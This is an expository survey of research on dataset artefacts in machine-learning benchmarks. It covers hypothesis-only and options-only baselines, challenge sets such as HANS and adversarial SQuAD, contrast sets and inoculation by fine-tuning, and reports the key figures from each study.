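Suppose three labels are equally common and a tenth of all hypotheses contain a word that occurs only in contradictions. A blind model can get all of those items right, and on the remaining 90% the best guess is right 37% of the time, so *B* is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.37, or about 43%, compared with a baseline *M* of 33%. No blind model can be expected to beat *B*, but a poor one may score well below it. A blind score far above *M* therefore shows that the visible part carries information about the answer, but a score near *M* does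 not rule this out, because the model may have failed to use that information.

### Ten NLI datasets

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets. They used only the hypotheses to train InferSent, a neural network that was then competitive on SNLI. Workers had written the hypotheses in two of the datasets. In five others, people had judged sentence pairs after software had paired the sentences or generated the hypotheses (four datasets) or after people or software had added or removed an adjective (one dataset). Software had converted the remaining three from datasets for other language tasks.

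| Dataset | Source of the pairs | Number of pairs | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Best full model in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote hypotheses | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote hypotheses | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% | 80.6% |
| SPR | Converted | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| FN+ | Converted | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.5% |
| JOCI | People judged pairs | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% | – |
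| SciTail | People judged pairs | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% | 77.3% |
| SICK | People judged pairs | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
| MPE | People judged pairs | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 56.3% |
| ADD-1 | People judged pairs | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 92.2% |
| DPR | Converted | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |

The blind model beat the majority baseline on six datasets. The largest relative gains were on the two whose hypotheses were written by workers. On SPR it also beat the best published full model. On the four datasets where it did not beat the baseline, it gave every item the same label. Those are also the four smallest datasets, so the model may have had too little data to find whatever clues they contain. The DPR result is close to meaningless because the best full model couldn't do the task either.

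Poliak and colleagues then looked for the source of the gains and got very different results on two of the converted datasets. FN+ pairs a sentence with a copy in which software has replaced one word, and the false copies were often ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations." In a sample of 50 hypotheses that the model correctly labelled true, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% in a sample of 50 that it correctly labelled false. Bad grammar has nothing to do with whether one sentence follows from another, so this difference is an artefact.

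SPR questions are about the participants in an event, for example whether they were sentient. The blind model got 94% of the sentience questions right, against a baseline of 76%. It labelled experts as sentient and a campaign as not sentient. These answers reflect knowledge about experts and campaigns that a person would use too. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias, "not strictly wrong", but still a reason to find out which items require the premise. The blind score shows that the premise is unnecessary but not which kind of bias is responsible, so someone has to read the items to find out.

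### Passages, questions and photographs

Tests of reading comprehension models can hide either the question or the passage. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) hid each separately on five benchmarks. They replaced the question with a random one, or the passage with random text that still contained the candidate answers, so they didn't have to change the models' designs.

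| Benchmark | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |

In the Children's Book Test, a model is given twenty sentences of a story and fills in the word missing from the next one, choosing from ten candidates. Models could often choose the right word without the story. Who-did-What asks for a person's name missing from a news report, given another report of the same events. A model that was not shown the question still chose the right person more than half the time, from an average of 3.5 candidates. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models memorised facts about particular people. CNN, a similar test, replaces names with anonymous labels, and models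 that saw only part of the input did much worse on it.

Some blind scores were higher than the full ones. On one of the twenty artificial tasks in the bAbI benchmark, a model given the wrong questions scored 60%, while a model given the right ones scored 39%. On the missing verbs in the Children's Book Test, an older type of model scored 55.7% without the story and 52.5% with it. The full models had all the information that the blind ones had, so they must have learned to use it less well. A full model's score is therefore not an upper limit on how well a model can do with only part of the input, and a small gap between full and blind scores may reflect a weak full model as much as a faulty dataset.

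Kaushik and Lipton praised SQuAD as unusually well designed, but its near-zero question-only score is partly due to their set-up. The blind model had to pick the right words out of gibberish that also contained the answers to other questions, which is much harder than choosing among ten candidates. Blind scores from different answer formats are therefore hard to compare.

Researchers have tested visual question answering models without the images for about as long as the task has existed. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trace these tests to the original VQA dataset, where "tennis" was very often the correct answer to questions about sports. On Visual7W, a later multiple-choice dataset, models given only the question and the candidate answers were competitive with models that also had the image.

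### Clues that need both halves

By 2019 researchers were also taking a low blind score as a sign that a dataset was sound. Feng and colleagues used two altered versions of SNLI to explain why a low score doesn't show this. In the first, they made three copies of every item, one per label, and replaced each premise with the name of the label. Every hypothesis appeared once with each label, so a hypothesis-only model could do no better than chance, but a model that also saw the premise could read the answer there.

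A premise-only test would catch that trick, so in the second version Feng and colleagues hid the label in both sentences, with one of three code words in the premise and one of another three in the hypothesis.

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
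| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so neither code word alone gives any information about the label, but the two together determine it. Because the artefact exists only in the combination, no blind model can beat the majority baseline, however much data it is trained on.

To see whether real data contain anything similar, Feng and colleagues gave a BERT classifier SNLI's hypotheses and only the last noun of each premise. The classifier scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% with the noun added. Researchers following Gururangan and colleagues' method would have called the 29.9% of items that the hypothesis-only model got wrong "hard". The gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of those items. In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The model correctly changed its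 answer to contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in SNLI's captions tend to be smiling.

Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the extra word looks useless to a person. That is debatable for "camera", since a person might also guess that a child facing a camera is smiling. But a guess about what usually happens near cameras is not a judgement about what this premise says, and the hypothesis-only test had missed this clue. The number of words that the two sentences share is another clue that neither contains on its own.

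### What full models do with a clue

A high blind score also does not prove that a model trained on whole items relies on the clue. The blind model had nothing else to use, while the model trained on whole items may have learned something better. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this with teaching a person from examples that contain a giveaway. A person who sees the whole example may learn the task properly, even though someone shown only the giveaway would have to use it.

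The researchers tested whether RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, relied on the hypothesis even when it could see the premise. RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI from hypotheses alone and 91% from whole items. The researchers selected items that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based one had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premises by hand so that the same hypotheses needed different labels. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" was false when the original premise put her in a lush green field, but true when the new premise had her crossing the Sahara on the ox. A model that relied on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and be wrong.

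On 300 rewritten SNLI items, the full model averaged about 73%. A word-based model that also saw both sentences scored 16%, so counting words did not help. The full model's accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when an undecided hypothesis became true. On another 300 items, from a two-label task in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, the full model scored 75% to 76%, against 82% on ordinary items. It clearly used the context, but its fall from 91% to 73% on SNLI suggests that it sometimes relied on the clue too, although the rewritten items may have been harder. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that high blind scores are "agnostic warning signs", meaning that a model could be ignoring the context but is not necessarily doing so.

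Rewriting premises by hand is slow, so Elazar and colleagues automated a similar check. They took each item that a model had labelled true or false and replaced the premise with one from a random item. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. They counted how often this happened in ten datasets for NLI, paraphrase detection, reading comprehension and questions about images. They also checked 50 swapped items per dataset by hand and found that the right answer had changed in 92% to 100% of them. They left out SNLI, which failed this check because so many of its captions describe similar scenes.

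The results varied much more by dataset than by model. Fine-tuned models changed their answers 97% to 100% of the time on RTE, a small NLI dataset, but only 47% to 82% of the time on MultiNLI. When the blind score was less than ten points above the baseline, nearly all the models used both halves of the input. Higher blind scores did not reliably predict whether models used both halves. On three reading comprehension datasets, blind models scored 32 to 71 points above the baseline, but full models still changed their answers more than 95% of the time when the context changed. On MultiNLI, blind models scored 20 to 30 points above the baseline, and full models often kept the same answer after the swap.

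The same check gave a less reassuring result on VQA v2, a rebalanced version of the original VQA dataset. The BLIP model changed its answer 90% of the time when the question changed and 65% of the time when the image changed. These figures suggest that it attends more to text than to images, although Elazar and colleagues describe these models as more attentive to images. Part of the gap is harmless, since the answer to a yes-or-no question is sometimes the same for different pictures.

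Prompted models are affected too. With no worked examples, a version of GPT-3 changed its answer on 93% of the swapped MultiNLI items. That fell to 66% with three examples and 62% with nine, while its ordinary accuracy rose. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised the benchmark, but that wouldn't explain why it did so well with no examples. A simpler possibility is that a few items from a flawed dataset can lead a model to rely on the flaw, even when its parameters don't change.

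Swapped items can also serve as training data. When Elazar and colleagues added them to MultiNLI's training set with the label "neutral", the share of answers that the T5-large model changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. However, a model that only counted shared words would also pass this check, since random sentences share few words.

A hypothesis-only classifier can also be used in training. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) attached one to a network and trained the network to encode the hypothesis in a way that made the label harder to predict. On a toy dataset where one letter marked every true hypothesis, this raised accuracy on test items without that clue from 50% to 100%. On real data the benefit was small. Networks trained this way on SNLI improved on nine of twelve other test sets, but by less than two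 points on eight of those. They did 1.75 points worse on SNLI's Hard items, where they might have been expected to improve.

### Choosing an option without the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) prompted four open language models to answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. They used MMLU, the school science test ARC, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. The models had no special training for this and saw only 5 to 25 worked examples in the prompt. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The best result was 58.5%, by LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the models may have told them apart by style.

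Balepur and colleagues first tested whether the models had memorised the answers. They restored the questions but made the options indistinguishable, for example by leaving them blank or printing the right answer four times. A model could then do well only by remembering which letter was correct, and only one result was even slightly above the baseline. This rules out rote recall of the answer letter fairly well, but a model could still have seen the items with the options in a different order.

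Balepur and colleagues next tested whether individual options gave away the answer. The models judged each option separately as true or false, and the researchers converted these judgements into a score comparable with the earlier results. A model scored 1/*k* if it accepted *k* options including the right one, 0 if it accepted only wrong ones, and 0.25, the same as for a guess, if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, this score was lower than when the models saw the four options together. The models were therefore comparing the options, much as a student might pick the only even number in a list. On HellaSwag, two of the models scored higher when they judged the options one at a time.

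Lastly, the models might have been working out the missing question. When Balepur and colleagues had them write a question to fit the options and then answer it, accuracy was about the same as before on ARC and MMLU. Substituting a random question lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases. They then read a sample of LLaMA-2's correct answers on ARC. In 43 of them, the invented question had an answer among the options, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original. When the model chose a wrong option, the invented question never matched the original. They concluded that guessing the question explained only part of the models' success.

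### What success without the question means

In 2025 Nikhil Chandak and colleagues cited models' high accuracy when shown only the answer options as evidence that multiple-choice benchmarks are flawed. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, dispute this. They tested twelve newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level Super GPQA. All scored well above chance without the questions, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. These models can also write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers can then examine.

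Reasoning raised accuracy in at least 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the question, and in 15 of 36 when they saw only the answer options. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason for longer made little difference to its options-only score. On Super GPQA, a graduate-level exam, three models scored about the same with and without the question when they answered without reasoning, but the gap widened when they reasoned.

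One of the researchers sorted 180 options-only reasoning traces on ARC by strategy. In some, the model used a superficial cue, such as 1.5 being the "messiest" number in a list, and these cues were associated with wrong answers. More often the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated ones that were false whatever the question was, noticed what several options had in common, or guessed the question. When a model guessed a question and then chose the right option, the guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose the wrong option, the guess matched 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU.

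In one test item, the task is to choose the best demonstration of an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat) from a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, the correct answer, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers removed this cue by replacing the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

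All this assumes that the written reasoning is related to how the model chose its answer. Balepur and colleagues tested this in three ways. They found that the traces usually supported the answer the model then gave, that the traces mentioned cues the researchers had planted, and that most answers were the same whether models answered directly or reasoned first. A plausible explanation made up after the choice could pass at least the first test, and the researchers call the traces only "soft evidence".

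*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditing tool that uses the same distinction. Three language models answer each item from its options alone and then guess the question. If they choose correctly but guess the wrong question, the tool reports a shortcut. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, options-only accuracy was 83%, but the tool found shortcuts in only 6% of items, compared with 12% in MMLU and 31% in HellaSwag. Removing all such items from twelve benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models.

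The drop from 83% to 6% probably makes TruthfulQA's options look more harmless than they are. The models guess the question after answering, so a correct guess shows that they could have inferred the question, not that they used it to choose an answer. A set of options can easily reveal both its subject and, through its wording, the right answer. Models may also have seen the items before. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, and a model that has memorised an item can supply the missing question without inferring it. An unchanged ranking is reassuring for anyone choosing between models, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

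Much of the disagreement is about what the test is for. A model that sees only the four options, works out that the question must be about recycling and picks the recyclable one has shown some knowledge of recycling, so its score on the full item isn't obviously undeserved. The same performance is a problem if the test is meant to measure careful reading of the question. Requiring free-form answers would remove the options that the model exploits, but a person or a program would then have to mark the answers.

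### Training on the test set

Prompting a model with incomplete items can't show how much of its blind score comes from the dataset. Brown and colleagues add back the training step from the original test, and because most image and video benchmarks have no training set, they train on the test set itself. They divide its questions into five groups, train a text-only model on four of them with the right answers but no images, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this for each group, so that every question is scored by a model that didn't train on it. They then subtract the model's score from before this training. The difference measures what the model learned from the other test questions rather than what it already knew.

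The model was Qwen2-7B. Its score was the average probability it gave to the right option or, for questions with numerical answers, a measure of how close its answer was to the correct one.

| Benchmark | What it is | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Spatial questions about videos of rooms | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | Counting, position and depth in images | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
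| MMStar | Questions chosen to need the image | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | General questions about videos | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | Questions with images that need expert knowledge | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

An ordinary blind test would not have shown the difference between MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. The untrained model scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the VSI-Bench questions, both about what guessing would give. Brown and colleagues calculated that training then added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

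VSI-Bench and CV-Bench generate their questions from templates, and their answers are badly skewed. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". When a CV-Bench question asks which of two objects is closer, books are the answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the answer in the 42 that mention one. To see which patterns mattered, Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, a set of simple decision trees, on hand-made features of the questions. On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, it scored 61.4%, against 29.9% for guessing from answer frequencies, and relied almost entirely on the average size of each type of object. Dishwashers in the benchmark average 90 cm on their longest side and vary by about 3 cm, so a model can estimate their size without the video.

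But dishwashers are about that size everywhere, so a model that learns this from the test's other questions has learned a fact about the world, as SPR's blind model had. The subtraction separates what Qwen2-7B knew beforehand from what it picked up during the test, and a model that already knew more about kitchens would have shown a smaller gain on the same questions. The preference for "2" and the tendency for books to be nearly always closer are more likely to be artefacts.

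On MMMU, by contrast, training barely improved the model's score, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from pretraining, and larger language models do score higher on MMMU without the images. The gain from training is near zero when the score is average probability, but 5.4 points when it is the share of right answers. GPT-4o might also have seen some of the questions before, or be good at using the answer options in the ways that Balepur and colleagues describe. Whatever the explanation, a score of 52% on these questions is no evidence that a model used the images.

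These patterns can mislead developers even if they never train on the test questions. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, using different rooms, and fine-tuned a video model on them. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1. Without the video, its score rose nearly as much, from 25.9 to 44.7. Someone who saw only the scores with video would have reported a large improvement in spatial understanding.

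The obvious remedy is to delete the questions that a blind model can easily answer. This lowers the blind score almost by definition, so Brown and colleagues measured the gap between a model's scores with and without the video, and compared each deletion with a random one of the same size. They removed 54% of VSI-Bench using hand-written rules based on how common or typical each answer was. The fine-tuned model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, which widened the gap from 12.4 to 16.7. Random deletion left the gap at 12.4. For another video model, Cambrian-S, the gap widened from 19.2 to 26.0, compared with 19.4 after random deletion.

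An automatic version, which deletes the most predictable questions in batches and recalculates after each batch, did less well. When it worked within each type of question and deleted the same 54%, it widened the fine-tuned model's gap to between 14.1 and 14.7. When it deleted 19.5% without balancing the types of question, the gap did not change. On MMMU, deleting the 100 questions on which training had helped most changed another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range for random deletions. This is consistent with MMMU having few learnable patterns, but the same model's gap hardly changed on the pruned VSI-Bench either, so that gap may not be a sensitive measure.

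Scoring every question also makes the choice of what to delete seem more objective than it is. Of the 1,132 questions that the random forest or the language model selected for removal, only 68 were selected by both. The hand-written rules deleted 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction and 2% of the easy ones, so the shorter benchmark tests a different mix of skills. Brown and colleagues released it as a separate test for that reason. They did not rerun their blind training on it, and deleting so many typical answers may have made the untypical ones predictable.

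## Tests where the clue points to the wrong answer

A partial-input test can show that a dataset contains a clue, but not that a model given whole items relies on it. Researchers check for that reliance with challenge sets, which are test sets built so that a suspected shortcut gives wrong answers. The premises that Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote by hand were a small challenge set.

Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer on 95% of ordinary items. A model that always follows it scores 95% on an ordinary test, only five points below a perfect model. On a challenge set containing only items where the shortcut fails, it scores 0%, while a model guessing between two answers scores about 50% and a perfect model scores 100%. Scoring far below chance, or making mistakes that all follow the suspected rule, is therefore much better evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy alone, which might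 only mean that the new items are harder.

### Distracting sentences

By 2017 the best reading comprehension model had an F1 score of 84.7 on SQuAD, compared with 91.2 for people. F1 here gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the answer key. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that models mostly looked for a sentence that shared words with the question. To test this, they added a sentence to the end of each passage that resembled the question but did not answer it.

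In one example from Jia and Liang, the passage is about the oldest quarterbacks to play in a Super Bowl, and the question is who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The answer is John Elway. When they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, BiDAF, a leading model, changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

Software wrote the first draft of each distracting sentence. It changed names, numbers and other key words in the question, chose a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, and combined the two into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar, and other workers threw out any sentence that contradicted the real answer. This left up to five sentences per question, and the main test used whichever one the model did worst on.

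Sixteen published models averaged 75.4 on the original passages and 36.4 with the distracting sentences. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5. Both drops are exaggerated because the lower scores count the worst of several attempts at each question, and anyone who answers the same question five times may get it wrong once. With one distracting sentence chosen at random, the models averaged 46.6 and people scored 89.2, a drop of about 29 points for the models and about three for people.

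The mistakes were also the kind that Jia and Liang had predicted. When each of four models went from a right answer to a wrong one after the change, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People's wrong answers came from that sentence only 27.3% of the time. BiDAF was more likely to keep its right answer when the question repeated a run of words from the passage, as expected of a model that matches words.

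### Shared words without entailment

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested a similar suspicion, that NLI models accept a hypothesis as true if all its words appear in the premise. A hypothesis-only test would miss this clue. In MultiNLI's training set, they counted 2,158 pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it.

They built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around this rule and two narrower versions of it. Software generated 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The model only has to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives an example of each rule failing, along with BERT's scores after fine-tuning on MultiNLI.

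| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis the rule wrongly accepts | BERT, rule right | BERT, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any hypothesis made of the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Accept any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

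BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. Three older models did even worse than BERT on most of the misleading pairs, and none scored above 11% on any of the three groups.

Difficulty alone can't easily explain scores so far below chance. Crowd workers did find HANS hard, averaging 76% on it, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study. But they did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), while BERT answered "entailment" to nearly everything. Three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%.

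Still, the rule can explain very little of BERT's 84% on MultiNLI. It applies to only 2,419 of the 392,702 training pairs, or 0.6%. If the proportion is similar in the test set, the rule can have added at most about half a percentage point. A looser habit, such as favouring "entailment" when two sentences share many words, could have added more, but HANS doesn't measure how much. It shows what BERT does when word overlap and meaning conflict, which is rare in MultiNLI.

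### A mirrored test of arguments

In another task, the clues seem to account for nearly all of BERT's success. The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a model a claim, a reason for it and two statements called warrants. The model must choose the warrant that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google."

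Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT on the task 20 times. The best run scored 77%, close to the 80% average for untrained people. The result surprised Niven and Kao because the task seems to require knowledge of the world and the training set had only 1,210 items.

They found that "not" was a clue. In 64% of items, only one of the two warrants contained the word, and that warrant was right 61% of the time. Choosing it whenever possible and guessing otherwise would score

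0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 = 0.57, or 57%.

On the test set alone, the warrant with "not" was right only 52% of the time, so BERT must also have used other clues. When Niven and Kao gave it only the warrants, without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71%.

The people who wrote the wrong warrants had made each one support the opposite claim, so Niven and Kao could add a copy of every test item with the claim negated and the answer switched. For example, when the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to it. Each pair of warrants then appears twice, with a different warrant correct each time. A model that ignores the claim chooses the same warrant both times and scores exactly 50%, whatever clues the warrants contain. On this expanded test, BERT averaged 50% and its best run scored 53%.

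Niven and Kao concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension." This fairly describes what BERT learned from these 1,210 items, but it doesn't show what BERT could have learned from better ones. When they also trained it on mirrored items, it did better than chance, though they attributed this to other clues in the combination of claim and warrant. The original 77% also overstates BERT's typical performance, since the median run scored 71% and five of the 20 runs failed to learn the training set properly.

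### Small edits by experts

Jia and Liang, McCoy and colleagues, and Niven and Kao each started with a particular shortcut. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a method that doesn't require identifying a shortcut first. Experts on a dataset, ideally the people who made it, edit test items slightly so that the right answer changes. Most of the wording stays the same, so most of the clues remain, but they now appear with a different answer. The original item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

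In one example, a model has to decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The original sentence correctly states that one photograph shows two similar chow dogs face to face. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes it false. The experts who wrote these edits didn't check them against a model as they worked, because this could have tied the test to that model's weaknesses. For most datasets, writing 1,000 edits took 17 to 50 hours.

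Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a leading model on each. They also measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model correctly answers the original and every edited version. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Deciding whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
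| IMDb | Judging whether a film review is favourable | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| NLVR2 | Checking a sentence against two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English | Finding which word a phrase belongs with | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic about a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

Consistency is bound to be lower than accuracy because the model has to be right several times. IMDb has one edited version per review, so if mistakes on the original and edited versions were unrelated, consistency would be about 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%. The actual figure is nearly the same, at 77.8%, so it gives little sign of a shortcut beyond the drop in accuracy. For UD English, the same calculation gives 30%, but the actual figure is 17.3%.

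In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" describes "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes "demanded". A program that always attaches the phrase to the same word gets only one of the two sentences right. Gardner and colleagues concluded that the program they tested almost never changed its choice based on the words after the preposition. The same program scored 95.7% on a standard test of sentence structure, where such cases are a small part of the total.

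To see whether the edited items were simply harder, the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, and nobody answered items they had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2. But these four don't include DROP, MC-TACO or UD English, where the models lost the most. Some of the DROP edits deliberately added reasoning steps. The model scored 67.5 on those items, but only 47.3 on items where the experts had changed the order of events. DROP's original questions about order usually follow the order of the passage, so losing that clue probably lowered the model's score more than the extra steps did.

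Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a model lacks an ability but not that it has one, because nobody can write every possible edit. The same is true of the other challenge sets. For example, a model that passes HANS has avoided three particular rules but may still follow others.

### Weak models and narrow training data

A model may fail a challenge set because it cannot do the task, or because nothing in its training data covered such items. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed distinguishing these cases by training the model further on a small number of challenge items, then testing it again on new challenge items and on the original test set.

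| Result of the extra training | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The challenge score recovers and the original score holds | The training data lacked such items | Hypotheses with "and true is true" added |
| Neither score changes much | The model has trouble learning to handle such items | Misspelt words |
| The original score falls | The two datasets differ in some systematic way | Questions about numbers |

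Most of their challenge items came from NLI tests that Aakanksha Naik and colleagues made in 2018 by altering existing sentence pairs. Adding "and true is true" to a hypothesis doesn't change its meaning, but it lowered models' scores. After training on only 100 altered pairs, an older NLI model recovered more than 90% of the drop in its score. It could probably already compare the sentences and only needed to learn to ignore the addition. Extra training helped little with misspelt words, even for a version of the model that took individual letters as input.

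The questions about numbers themselves contained artefacts. Training on 100 of them completely closed the gap between the model's scores on the original and challenge sets, although a model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and that 95% of those were neutral. Three simple rules were enough to score over 80%. The model had learned these artefacts, and its score on the original set fell as a result.

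Liu and colleagues also trained BiDAF on 400 passages with Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. The model recovered more than 60% of the lost points but did worse on ordinary SQuAD questions. Such gains may not carry over to other distracting sentences, as Jia and Liang had already found. When they added distracting sentences throughout BiDAF's training set, its score on their test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distracting sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers. The retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for a model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

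Training BERT on HANS-like examples taught it something that generalised beyond their templates, but not reliably. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to MultiNLI's training set. BERT then scored about 100% on HANS and slightly better than before on MultiNLI. To check whether BERT had only memorised the templates, they repeated the training with some templates left out and tested it on those.

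BERT's accuracy on false pairs with adverbs such as "probably", a template omitted from the extra training data, rose from 8% to 84%. Its accuracy on another omitted template, true pairs with a passive premise, fell from 100% to 0%. The passive premises still in the extra training data all came with false hypotheses, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut. Accuracy also rose on the misleading pairs in a different research group's set of sentences about comparisons, from 28% to 73% for short sentences and from 26% to 33% for long ones.

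These results suggest that BERT's failure on HANS came largely from its training data. Yoav Goldberg had found in 2019 that the same version of BERT could match subjects with their verbs, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet in McCoy and colleagues' test, it got none of the false pairs right when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". BERT seems to have had the grammatical knowledge but not to have learned from MultiNLI that this knowledge mattered for inference.

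*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes a similar experiment on drawing inferences from tables. Training RoBERTa further on 100 to 300 altered items improved its accuracy on the difficult altered items but lowered it on the original test sets.

A challenge score can also depend on luck. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into a label. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but between 5% and 55% on the HANS pairs where overlapping words are misleading. On pairs that swapped subject and object, scores ranged from 0% to 66%, so the score of zero in the original HANS study was one result from a wide range.

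Models that score higher on HANS seem to have found different solutions from those that score lower. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the two groups lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of possible weights where a model makes few training errors, surrounded by worse weights. MultiNLI's training data evidently allow at least two good solutions, which score similarly on its ordinary test. A single HANS score is therefore weak evidence about BERT in general, as is a MultiNLI score about which rules a particular copy of BERT has learned.

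### Test sets rebuilt by the original recipe

Some researchers have instead tried to make new test items as similar to the old ones as possible. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs, by drawing new photographs from the same sources and following the original instructions for choosing them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

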